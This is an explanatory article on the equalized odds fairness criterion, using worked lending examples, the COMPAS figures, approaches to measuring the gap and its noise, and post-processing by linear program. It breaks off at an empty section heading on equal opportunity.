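# Equalized Odds: Defining It, Achieving It by Post-Processing, and the Causal-Graph Case Against It

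## Error rates, groups and three kinds of fairness test

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion that requires a model making predictions about people to have the same error rates in every group. In lending, for example, people who will repay a loan must have the same chance of approval whatever their race, and the chance of approval among people who will not repay must also be the same for every race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced the criterion, which is now one of the standard tests in algorithmic fairness.

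A bank might train a model on past mortgages to predict an *outcome*, Y, which is 1 if the applicant repays on time and 0 if not. Many models first produce a numerical *score*, R, for each applicant. The bank then chooses a threshold to turn the score into a yes/no *prediction*, Ŷ, which is 1 (approve) for applicants above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The *protected attribute*, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as race, sex or age.

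### The four-cell table

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, work through an invented case of this kind with 8,000 mortgage applications. Age is the protected attribute. Of the applicants, 6,000 belong to an experienced workforce and 2,000 to a young one. (In their story the model only picks applications for closer study; counting those as approvals keeps things simple.) One of the classifiers they consider gives these counts:

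| | Experienced, approved | Experienced, rejected | Young, approved | Young, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 1,400 | 600 | 140 | 60 |
| Did not repay | 1,200 | 2,800 | 540 | 1,260 |

Each group's applicants fall into four categories. True positives are approved and repay, while false positives are approved but fail to repay. False negatives are rejected but would have repaid, and true negatives are rejected and would not have repaid. Equalized odds and its rivals use rates calculated by dividing these counts by totals.

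| Rate | How to compute it | Experienced | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all who repaid ÷ everyone | 33% | 10% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | approved and repaid ÷ all who repaid | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | approved but did not repay ÷ all who did not repay | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | approved and repaid ÷ all approved | 54% | 21% |
| Approval rate | all approved ÷ everyone | 43% | 34% |

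TPR and FPR, calculated along the rows of the count table, give the chance of approval for applicants who will repay and for those who won't. Precision is the chance that an approved applicant repays, which is what a loan officer wants to know. This classifier has the same TPR and FPR in both groups, yet an approved experienced applicant is more than twice as likely to repay as an approved young one because the groups have different base rates. Among the young there are nine non-payers for every payer, so the 30% of non-payers who are approved (540 people) far outnumber the 70% of payers who are approved (140).

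Which error harms the person depends on which outcome is coded as 1. In lending, 1 means repayment, so a false negative harms someone who would have repaid by denying them a loan. In criminal justice, 1 usually means a new arrest and a positive prediction is a high-risk label, so the harmful error is the false positive. Readers who move between the two literatures often confuse these.

### Independence, and what each test holds fixed

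Two facts are independent when learning one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose Ana and Ben take the same train to work, and nothing else links their arrival times. Ana is more likely to be late on days when Ben is late, so their lateness is not independent. But once you know how late the train was, if at all, learning that Ben is late gives you no further reason to expect Ana to be late. Their lateness is *conditionally independent* given the state of the train. In symbols, ⊥ means "is independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

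Researchers have proposed dozens of group fairness metrics, but most are closely related to three conditions, which *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) lists as independence, separation and sufficiency. The three conditions differ in what the analyst holds fixed before comparing the groups.

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the prediction to be independent of the group, Ŷ ⊥ A, without conditioning on any other variable. The bank must therefore approve the same share of each group. The classifier above fails this test because it approves 43% of one group and 34% of the other. It also narrowly fails the looser "80% rule" from American discrimination law, under which the lower approval rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. The ratio here is 0.78.

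*Equalized odds* requires the prediction to be independent of the group given the true outcome, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Approval must not depend on the group among people who repay, or among people who do not. For yes/no predictions, this means equal TPR and equal FPR across groups, and the classifier above meets both conditions.

*Calibration by group* compares people with the same score. Among people who receive a score of 0.8, for example, 80% must repay in every group. For a yes/no prediction without a score, the nearest equivalent includes equal precision across groups, but the classifier's precision differs widely between them. This is an instance of a general conflict between calibration and equalized odds when base rates differ.

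### Why leaving out the protected attribute does not settle the matter

A simpler remedy, called fairness through unawareness, would be to keep race, sex or age out of the model. Hardt and colleagues reject it because of *redundant encodings*, which are other features that can be used to infer the protected attribute. Suppose the bank deletes age but keeps length of credit history and time in the current job, which both tend to rise with age. Young applicants in the data repay less often, so a model trained for accuracy will put weight on those features partly because they stand in for age, and its predictions may be much the same as before.

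Such stand-ins are common in lending. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) of the lender Upstart names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations. American lenders rarely have an applicant's race on file, so when they test for discrimination they commonly estimate race from surname and address. A model that has both can make the same estimate.

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested the mechanism directly at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator. He took real data on mortgage decisions, added a simulated bias against an ethnic group, and trained a standard machine-learning model on the result without ethnicity as an input. The model reproduced the bias. Because Tenev added the bias himself, its source is known, but a simulation cannot measure how large the effect is in any actual lender's portfolio.

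The bank could also try to delete the features that stand in for group membership, but sometimes nobody can find them. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* describes models that accurately predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which experts generally do not think a human can do. The result held across hospitals and types of scan, and the researchers could not identify any feature of the images that explained it. Even in an ordinary table of loan data, a stand-in can escape the usual checks. Sharma gives the example of a yes/no feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for a few people inside it. Its overall association with the group may be weak, but anyone with a 1 is certainly a member.

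Deleting features that reveal a person's group also reduces accuracy, because those features are often relevant to the decision. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, whom *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes at length, regard this as the central difficulty. Credit history, for example, reveals age but also helps predict who will repay. Sharma proposes altering such a feature until it no longer singles out a group, for instance by trimming very long credit histories, so that it keeps some of its predictive value. This may well be worth doing, but the only way to find out how often the finished model errs in each group is to examine its predictions group by group.

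### From COMPAS to equalized odds

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published in May 2016 by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, examined the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to more than 7,000 people after their arrest in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS erred about equally often on Black and white defendants, but in different ways. It wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the white rate, and it more often mislabelled white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, the company that made the program, disputed the analysis. A single accuracy figure would have concealed this pattern, and much later work grew out of the argument over which figure ought to be equal across groups.

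The paper by Hardt, Price and Srebro followed that October. Their case study is credit scores, and their main criticism is of demographic parity, then a common formal definition of non-discrimination. They raise two objections to it.

Demographic parity can rule out a perfect predictor. If the bank in the mortgage example could foresee exactly who would repay and approved only those people, it would approve 2,000 of the 6,000 experienced applicants (33%) and 200 of the 2,000 young ones (10%). To equalize these rates, as parity requires, it would have to lend to about 467 young applicants who it knows will not repay, turn away 1,400 experienced applicants who it knows will, or do some of each. Hardt and colleagues think a perfect predictor can hardly count as discriminatory, since it matches what happens. Their argument depends on the recorded outcome being a fair measure, which is easier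 to accept for loan repayment than for arrests.

The other objection is that demographic parity does not guarantee fairness, because it constrains only the share of each group that the bank approves, not which applicants. Another classifier that Bargh and colleagues consider approves exactly 30% of each group, but 78% of the approved experienced applicants repay, compared with 23% of the approved young applicants. Parity would still hold even if a bank chose its young applicants by lottery. Hardt and colleagues point out that this kind of disparity arises without malice when a lender has little data on one group and so predicts badly for it.

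These objections go back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which describes three cases in which parity holds but individuals are still treated unfairly. The most troubling is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a decision-maker picks unqualified members of a group, watches them fail, and cites the failures as grounds for excluding the group later. The paper reports a milder version in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest. In the second case, the decision-maker is merely ignorant. If the most talented students in one community go into engineering and those in another go into finance, a recruiter who looks only for finance graduates may meet the quota in both and still miss the best people in one of them. The third case concerns subsets. An advertiser can show an advertisement to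 equal shares of two groups while choosing the likely buyers in one and the unlikely buyers in the other. Equalized odds has the same weakness, since error rates can be equal for women and men overall but very unequal for some subset of women.

Equalized odds does better than demographic parity on the two points that Hardt and colleagues raise. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in every group, so it always passes. A lender that selects carefully in one group and by lottery in the other fails, because a lottery approves payers and non-payers at the same rate and careful selection does not.

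Can a bank have both? Only in special cases, and the algebra is short. In any group,

approval rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR.

If equalized odds holds, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, and subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

gap in approval rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

Demographic parity requires the left side to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR, in which case the prediction carries no information about who will repay. Bargh and colleagues derive this result and illustrate it with a classifier that approves 30% of payers and 30% of non-payers in each group, which satisfies both criteria but is no better than approving people at random. For the classifier in the table above, the formula gives a difference in approval rates of 23.3 points × 0.4, or 9.3 points. The formula also implies that, under equalized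 odds, a better predictor widens the gap in approval rates, up to the full gap in base rates when prediction is perfect.

Demographic parity still has defenders. Dwork and colleagues grant that it neutralizes redundant encodings, because if approval rates are equal, it no longer matters whether the model has inferred an applicant's group from the ZIP code. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes it as "non-conservative" because enforcing it often means changing the status quo, which is an advantage to anyone who thinks the status quo unjust. The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where flawed or biased measurement makes the recorded outcome untrustworthy, but warns that it misleads where base rates differ. These two pieces of advice can conflict, because base rates are calculated from recorded outcomes and a difference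 between groups may come from the flawed measurement.

The largest practical advantage of demographic parity is that it can be tested without outcome data. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights includes an equivalent check in its framework for assessing indirect discrimination when an organisation uses profiling to select people for investigation. The true outcomes for people who were not selected may never be known, and equalized odds cannot be computed without them. A bank, for example, needs to know which applicants would have repaid to calculate its true positive rate, and it usually doesn't know this for the applicants it turned down.

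## Stating equalized odds and measuring it on data

If the bank knows who repaid, at least for a large sample of past applicants, it can check whether its model satisfies equalized odds, Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Hardt and colleagues point out that this criterion lets the prediction depend on the group, but only through the outcome.

For a yes/no prediction and two groups, numbered 0 and 1, the criterion comes down to two equations:

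Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The top equation requires the TPR to be equal in both groups, and the bottom one requires the same of the FPR. Many studies report the false negative rate (FNR) instead of the TPR. The FNR is the share of people with outcome 1 to whom the model gives a 0. Because it equals 1 − TPR, the gap between groups is the same size for both rates.

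On a chart with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, each group is a single point. Equalized odds holds when all the groups are at the same point, as the two groups in the mortgage example are, with an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 70%.

### Equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, which keeps only the top equation. They reason that outcome 1 is often the "advantaged" one, such as repaying a loan, and that people who will repay should have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group. The criterion places no condition on people who will default. On the chart, the groups' points must be at the same height but can differ horizontally. A bank that approves 70% of repayers in both age groups, but 30% of experienced non-payers and 50% of young non-payers, satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

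Unlike equalized odds, equal opportunity depends on which outcome the analyst codes as 1. In both lending datasets that *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) examines, the model predicts default, so the "true positive rate" is the share of defaulters whom the model flags. A standard software check for equal opportunity will therefore compare the share of defaulters flagged in each group, and a model can pass it while rejecting good borrowers at very different rates across groups.

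### Scores, and outcomes with more than two values

The definition carries over to a score: R must be independent of A given Y. To see what this means in practice, take one group and move the threshold t from the top of the scale to the bottom, plotting the FPR and TPR at each stop. The line this traces is the group's ROC curve, and its point at threshold t is

C(t) = ( Pr(R > t | Y = 0), Pr(R > t | Y = 1) ), computed within the group.

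A score satisfies equalized odds exactly when the groups' curves coincide at every threshold t, meaning that C(t) is the same point in every group. Applying any one threshold to all groups then gives a yes/no prediction that also satisfies equalized odds.

A score can violate equalized odds even when both groups have the same ROC curve. If a score satisfies equalized odds and we add 20 points to every experienced applicant's score, neither curve changes, because everyone keeps the same rank within their own group. But a cut-off of 620 now accepts experienced applicants whom it used to exclude, so the two groups land on different points of the same curve. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" as opposed to "identical". So equal areas under the curves, a common summary of how well a score ranks people, do not show that the score satisfies equalized odds.

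Some outcomes have more than two values. A borrower might pay on time, pay late or default. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) extends equalized odds to this case by requiring the same *confusion matrix* in every group. The matrix has a row for each true outcome and a column for each predicted one, and each entry is the share of people with that true outcome who receive that prediction. With two outcomes, this reduces to equal TPR and equal FPR.

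Sabato and colleagues consider a looser version that compares only the share of correct predictions for each true outcome. In one of their examples, the model gets 20% of one class right in both groups. It misclassifies the remaining 80%, split 40–40 between the other two classes in one group and 60–20 in the other. The model would meet the looser version for that class, but they reject this version because which mistake the model makes can matter a great deal, for instance when a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. It can also matter to a late payer whom a bank's model marks as a future defaulter.

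### The steps of a measurement

The choice of outcome affects every rate calculated from it. The credit-score study in Hardt and colleagues' paper uses 301,536 American scores from 2003 and counts people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months. A score of 620, a common cut-off for prime loans, corresponds to a default rate of 18% by that definition but only about 2% on an individual new loan. Under the broad definition, someone who keeps up with the mortgage but falls 90 days behind on a store card is a non-payer, and approving that person is a false positive. Hardt and colleagues advise that people who know the field examine the outcome closely, since the record of it may be biased.

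The bank must next define the groups, including where "young" ends and whose classification of race or sex to use. Each further split, such as dividing young people into women and men, leaves fewer people for calculating each rate, and comparing many groups at once brings other difficulties.

The next step is to fix the threshold at the value the bank will use, because the same score can have a large gap at one threshold and a small one at another.

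Once those choices are made, the next step is to count the four cells for each group and divide to get the true and false positive rates. The applicants should be people whose records were not used to train the model, since models usually do better on data they were trained on. The remaining steps, summarizing the difference between the groups and stating how uncertain it is, are harder than they look.

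### Which gap to report

Comparing two groups gives two differences, one in TPR and one in FPR, but people usually want one number. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, reports the larger difference by default or, on request, their mean. With more than two groups, it computes each difference between the highest and lowest group rates. Fairlearn also offers a ratio. For TPR and FPR separately, it divides the lowest group rate by the highest, then reports the smaller result, so 1 means parity. AIF360, another open-source toolkit, subtracts the privileged group's rates from the unprivileged group's and averages the two signed differences.

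These measures agree on what perfect equality looks like, with one exception, and disagree about almost everything else. Here are three invented lending models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, experienced / young | 80% / 70% | 80% / 66% | 80% / 60% |
| FPR, experienced / young | 20% / 10% | 20% / 18% | 10% / 30% |
| Larger gap (0 is best) | 10 points | 14 points | 20 points |
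| Mean gap (0 is best) | 10 points | 8 points | 20 points |
| Smaller ratio (1 is best) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Signed average (0 is best) | −10 points | −8 points | 0 points |

A bank would prefer Model 1 if it compared the models by the larger gap, but Model 2 if it used the mean or the ratio. *A Differentiable Distance Approximation for Fairer Image Classification* (2022) uses both the maximum, to indicate a model's peak bias, and the average, to indicate its bias in most cases.

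Model 3 is the worst of the three on every other measure but perfect on the signed average, because young repayers' lower approval rate cancels young non-payers' higher one. This is the pattern to expect when a model predicts badly for one group. In the review thread for Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, the library's maintainers noticed this cancelling and decided to take absolute values before averaging. One of them advised computing the FPR and FNR separately to make any trade-off between them explicit. That is good advice, and it adds only one line to a report.

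The choice between differences and ratios matters most when rates are small. If a model wrongly approves 0.2% of one group's non-payers and 0.1% of another's, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but the ratio is 0.5. Sabato and colleagues object to both kinds of measure because, for rare outcomes, differences are near zero for any reasonable classifier and ratios can grow without limit. They propose a measure that is easier to interpret, which is the smallest fraction of the population that the model must have treated differently from a common baseline to produce the observed rates. Under a common baseline, people with the same outcome have the same chance of each prediction, whatever their group.

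None of these measures has a fixed threshold for unfairness. Some researchers regard a difference below 0.1 as acceptable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applies that rule to the difference in positive prediction rates and describes it as a research convention that is not legally binding in any of the areas the paper covers.

### How much of the gap is noise

A rate computed from a sample is an estimate. If n people stand behind it and the true rate is p, its standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 repayers in a group and a TPR near 0.5, that is √(0.25/100) = 0.05. The gap between two such groups inherits the error of both estimates:

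standard error of the gap = √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07

95% interval = gap ± 1.96 × 0.07 ≈ gap ± 0.14

So a measured gap of 10 points is compatible with no true gap at all, and also with a true gap of 24 points.

The n in the formula is the number of repayers, not applicants. In the mortgage example only one young applicant in ten repays, so the bank needs about 1,000 young applicants to get 100 repayers. To narrow the interval to ±5 points, it needs about 770 repayers in each group, and therefore about 7,700 young applicants. The classifier in that example has a TPR of exactly 70% in both groups, but the young group's TPR is measured on only 200 repayers, so the interval around the gap of zero is almost ±7 points.

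Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside, reasoning that eight numbers describe the whole joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome, and that reasonably balanced data are enough to estimate them closely. This argument is fair for two large groups but much weaker for the small groups that anti-discrimination audits often examine.

Noise also biases the popular summary measures upward. An absolute gap cannot be negative, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out on average. With 100 repayers per group and a TPR near 0.5, a model with no true gap will show an average absolute TPR gap of between 5 and 6 points. If the FPR is equally noisy, the larger of the two gaps will average about 8 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that many commonly used summaries have this bias and that it is worst when some groups have noisy estimates. It also finds that the bootstrap,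 the usual general-purpose way to get an interval, can fail badly here. The bootstrap resamples the data at random and recomputes the gap each time, which adds new noise to the noise already in the data and makes the recomputed gaps higher still on average. An auditor can avoid most of these problems by reporting the TPR gap and the FPR gap with their signs and giving each its own interval.

The ±1.96 rule relies on the estimates following a bell curve, which they don't in very small groups. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for checking models group by group, uses a different formula, the Wilson interval, for rates such as the TPR. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) chooses a method based on the counts. For a TPR gap, it uses the bell-curve interval if there are at least 30 approved repayers and 30 rejected repayers both inside the group and outside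 it. If any of these four counts is smaller, it starts from a flat prior, which treats every set of underlying probabilities as equally plausible beforehand, and updates it on the counts. It then draws many sets of probabilities from the result, computes the gap for each, and takes the middle 95% of those gaps as the interval.

They tried this mainly on differences in positive prediction rates, training and testing a model on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small subgroup in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded a fixed threshold of 0.1 in roughly half the splits, depending on who was in the test set. Their test detected no significant gap in any split. In census data on income, a large subgroup had a gap below 0.1 that was still statistically significant.

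The test checks whether the gap is exactly zero, so with enough data nearly every real model will fail it, some with a gap of a percentage point or less. A significant result shows only that a gap exists, so the bank needs the size of the gap and its interval to decide whether to act.

### The COMPAS figures

The best-known measurement of this kind is ProPublica's study of COMPAS. In that study, outcome 1 is the bad outcome, a new arrest, and prediction 1 is a rating of "higher risk".

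ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* starts from the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and keeps the 11,757 assessed before trial. The journalists matched these to court records by name and date of birth, and found a wrong match in 3.75% of a random sample of 400. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. They chose two years because Northpointe's guide describes the score as a prediction over that period. After removing people whose records covered too short a period, they had 7,214 left. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated scores of 5 and up as higher risk because, according to the guide, medium and high scores attract more interest from supervising agencies.

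| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest: rated low / higher risk | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| New arrest: rated low / higher risk | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

The FPR gap is 21 points, with a 95% interval of about ±3. The FNR gap is 20 points (±4) in the opposite direction. Chance cannot explain gaps this size in groups this large. By Sabato and colleagues' measure, COMPAS treated at least 12% of these defendants differently from any common baseline. Yet the score ranked people about equally well in both groups, putting a random pair of defendants in the right order 62.5% of the time for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. Northpointe instead defended the scores by how often people with a given rating went on to reoffend.

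The cut-off also affects the measured disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The difference between the groups shrank from 21 percentage points to 11, but the ratio grew from about two to about three. Both are standard measures, so the stricter cut-off can be called fairer based on the difference or less fair based on the ratio.

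ProPublica's file also contained a mistake, which went unnoticed for three years while researchers used the data to test new methods. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had correctly dropped people who had no new arrest and were scored too late for two full years of follow-up, but had kept people scored equally late who were arrested again. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. After the correction, precision (the share of defendants rated higher risk who had a new arrest) fell from 63% to 55% among Black defendants and from 59% to 49% among white defendants.

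The error rates barely moved. The FPR involves only people with no new arrest, so extra reoffenders cannot affect it. The FNR involves only reoffenders, and the 998 had almost the same mix of scores as the rest. Similarly, a bank with few defaults can oversample defaulters for an audit without distorting the TPR or FPR, if it picks them without regard to their scores. It cannot then use the same table to measure precision.

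### What a gap can prove

Hardt and colleagues present equalized odds as a way to discover and measure concerns that people who know the field then need to investigate. They write that satisfying it does not conclusively prove fairness and that violating it does not prove unfairness. This is because equalized odds is what they call *oblivious*, meaning that it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the prediction or score. Demographic parity and calibration by group are also oblivious. Two lenders with identical tables of counts will get identical results on these tests, even if one uses race directly and the other has never recorded it.

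Besides the table, ProPublica fitted a statistical model that held prior crimes, age, gender and later reoffending fixed, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white ones to receive a higher score. Whether it is fair to hold prior crimes fixed depends on how they came to be on the record, so an auditor would need to know how the police in Broward County made arrests.

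## Post-processing a yes/no classifier

A bank that finds a gap in error rates can change some of its model's decisions afterwards instead of retraining the model. This is called post-processing. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do it with the fewest errors, and *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes it as a standard tool for enforcing error-rate constraints. Post-processing suits a bank that buys its predictions from a vendor and sees only "approve" or "reject".

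The bank needs a sample of past applicants whose prediction, group and outcome it knows to calculate the adjustment. For each new applicant, it needs only the prediction and the group. But the Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* points out that the bank may not know the group, or the law may not let the bank use it.

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants. An error is either a rejected repayer or an approved defaulter.

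| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers (approved) | 500 (400) | 300 (120) |
| Defaulters (approved) | 500 (200) | 700 (70) |
| TPR | 80% | 40% |
| FPR | 40% | 10% |
| Errors | 300 | 250 |

### Four probabilities

Hardt and colleagues call the adjusted prediction a *derived predictor*, written Ỹ. It may depend on the old prediction, the group and random chance, but on nothing else about the applicant. With yes/no predictions and two groups, the bank can therefore tell only four kinds of applicant apart, and all it can choose is each kind's chance of approval:

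- k₀ and k₁ are the chances that the bank approves someone in group 0 or group 1 whom the model approved ("keep").
- s₀ and s₁ are the chances that it approves someone in group 0 or group 1 whom the model rejected ("second chance").

Setting both k's to 1 and both s's to 0 leaves the model's decisions unchanged. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) describes this method as randomly flipping decisions, where 1 − k is the chance of turning a yes into a no and s is the chance of turning a no into a yes.

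The new error rates follow directly. In group 0 the model approves 80% of repayers and rejects 20%, so the new TPR is 0.8k₀ + 0.2s₀. In any group,

new TPR = k × TPR + s × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = k × FPR + s × (1 − FPR)

The same k and s appear in both lines because the coin flip doesn't depend on whether an applicant repays or defaults. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, state that the new prediction is independent of the outcome given the group and the old prediction. So if the bank raises a group's TPR by approving more of its rejected applicants, it also raises the group's FPR.

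### The points each group can reach

Suppose first that the bank does not randomize, so k and s are each 0 or 1. It then has four possible rules for a group, and each gives one point on the chart of FPR against TPR.

| Rule | k | s | (FPR, TPR) | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Keep the model's decisions | 1 | 0 | (FPR, TPR) | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.4) |
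| Reverse every decision | 0 | 1 | (1 − FPR, 1 − TPR) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.6) |
| Approve everyone | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Any other k and s amount to choosing among these four rules at random, so the resulting rates are a weighted average of the rules' rates. The weighted averages of four points are exactly the points in the quadrilateral with those four corners. A predictor is therefore derived from the old one exactly when each group's point lies in that group's quadrilateral, as Hardt and colleagues prove.

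Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the bank must choose from the area where the quadrilaterals overlap. They always share the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which the bank can reach with a lottery that ignores the model. Tang and Zhang prove that if the predictor is useful in both groups, the overlap also contains points better than a lottery. If the model did no better than chance in group 1, that group's quadrilateral would collapse onto the diagonal, and the bank could offer group 0 nothing better than a lottery either.

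Good points have a high TPR and a low FPR, so only the upper edges matter. Group 0's upper edge leaves (0, 0) along the line TPR = 2 × FPR, until it reaches (0.4, 0.8). From (0.1, 0.4), group 1's upper edge runs to (1, 1) along TPR = 1/3 + 2/3 × FPR. The two edges cross where

2 × FPR = 1/3 + 2/3 × FPR, which gives FPR = 0.25 and TPR = 0.5.

To the left of the crossing, group 0's edge is lower and limits the rates both groups can reach. To the right, group 1's edge is the limit. The overlap is a smaller quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (0.25, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0.75, 0.5).

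### The linear program

In a linear program, the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the four probabilities, and the bank minimises

repayers × (1 − new TPR) + defaulters × new FPR, added up over the groups,

while requiring the new TPRs to be equal, the new FPRs to be equal, and every probability to lie between 0 and 1. With the example's numbers, the program is:

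minimise 800 − 200k₀ + 200s₀ − 50k₁ + 450s₁

subject to

0.8k₀ + 0.2s₀ = 0.4k₁ + 0.6s₁ (equal TPR)

0.4k₀ + 0.6s₀ = 0.1k₁ + 0.9s₁ (equal FPR)

0 ≤ k₀, s₀, k₁, s₁ ≤ 1

The 800 is the number of errors the bank makes if it rejects everyone, one for each repayer. Keeping group 0's 600 approvals gets 400 repayers right and 200 defaulters wrong, for a net of 200 fewer errors. Approving all 810 rejected applicants in group 1 would get 180 repayers right and 630 defaulters wrong, for a net of 450 more errors.

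A linear program always has a best solution at a corner of the allowed region, so we only need to check the region's four corners. At a shared point the total is 800 × (1 − TPR) + 1,200 × FPR.

| Shared point (FPR, TPR) | Rejected repayers | Approved defaulters | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| **(0.25, 0.5)** | **400** | **300** | **700** |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| (0.75, 0.5) | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |

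The crossing is the best choice here, but it would not be for every lender, because Hardt and colleagues let the two kinds of error have different costs. If approving a defaulter costs 1.5 times as much as rejecting a repayer, the crossing costs 400 + 1.5 × 300 = 850, against 800 for rejecting everyone. The best derived predictor that satisfies equalized odds then rejects everyone, even though the original model, at a cost of 685, was worth using. In this example, rejecting everyone becomes the better choice once approving a defaulter costs more than 4/3 as much as rejecting a repayer.

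In IBM's AIF360 toolkit, *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) minimises the sum of FPR − TPR over the groups rather than the number of errors, which counts repayers and defaulters as if there were equally many of each. Both objectives lead to the same crossing here. But if the sample had more than two defaulters for every repayer, with the same error rates, rejecting everyone would produce the fewest errors, and AIF360 would still choose the crossing.

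More than one choice of the four probabilities can also tie for best. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, give the case where exactly half of all applicants repay. Raising all four probabilities by the same amount, if none goes above 1, then adds as many right decisions as wrong ones.

### Reaching the shared point

To move group 0 from (0.4, 0.8) down its edge towards (0, 0), the bank keeps each approval with probability 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 and leaves rejections unchanged. To move group 1 from (0.1, 0.4) up its edge towards (1, 1), the bank keeps every approval and approves each rejected applicant with probability 1/6, which gives an FPR of 0.1 + 0.9/6 = 0.25 and a TPR of 0.4 + 0.6/6 = 0.5.

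The results, averaged over the coin flips, are:

| | Group 0 before | Group 0 after | Group 1 before | Group 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved repayers | 400 | 250 | 120 | 150 |
| Approved defaulters | 200 | 125 | 70 | 175 |
| TPR | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| FPR | 40% | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| Share of approved who repay | 67% | 67% | 63% | 46% |
| Errors | 300 | 375 | 250 | 325 |

The correction raises errors from 550 to 700 out of 2,000. Rejecting everyone would produce 800 errors, which is 250 more than the original model and 100 more than the corrected one.

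### Who bears the cost

Post-processing closes the 40-point TPR gap by raising group 1's TPR 10 points and lowering group 0's by 30. As a result, 150 repayers in group 0 lose a loan they would have had, and 30 repayers in group 1 gain one. Group 1 also gets 105 more loans that end in default.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this *levelling down*: reaching equality partly by making the better-off group worse off, when its loss does nothing to help the other group. The example fits, because the 150 lost loans achieved nothing except equality. The bank could have given group 1 its one-in-six second chance and left group 0 alone, with 625 errors, and the 30 extra repayers in group 1 would have been just as well off.

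They also explain that this happens often because requiring equal rates does not determine what the common rate should be. The developer therefore picks the most accurate option, which usually means changing the decisions in both groups that reduce accuracy least. They add that fairness reports tend to give only the gap between groups, which hides the result. Such a report on this bank would show the TPR gap falling from 40 points to zero. It should show both groups' rates, before and after.

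The bank could not have raised group 1 to group 0's level with this model. At an FPR of 40%, the highest TPR that any derived predictor can give group 1 is 60%, compared with group 0's 80%. Under equalized odds, group 0 must therefore have a lower TPR or a higher FPR unless the bank finds a better way to predict for group 1. Whether it can depends on the data and the model.

Accuracy falls in both groups, from 70% to 62.5% in group 0 and from 75% to 67.5% in group 1. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) also reports that every subgroup loses a similar amount of accuracy under a method that adjusts score thresholds.

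### Equal opportunity for contrast

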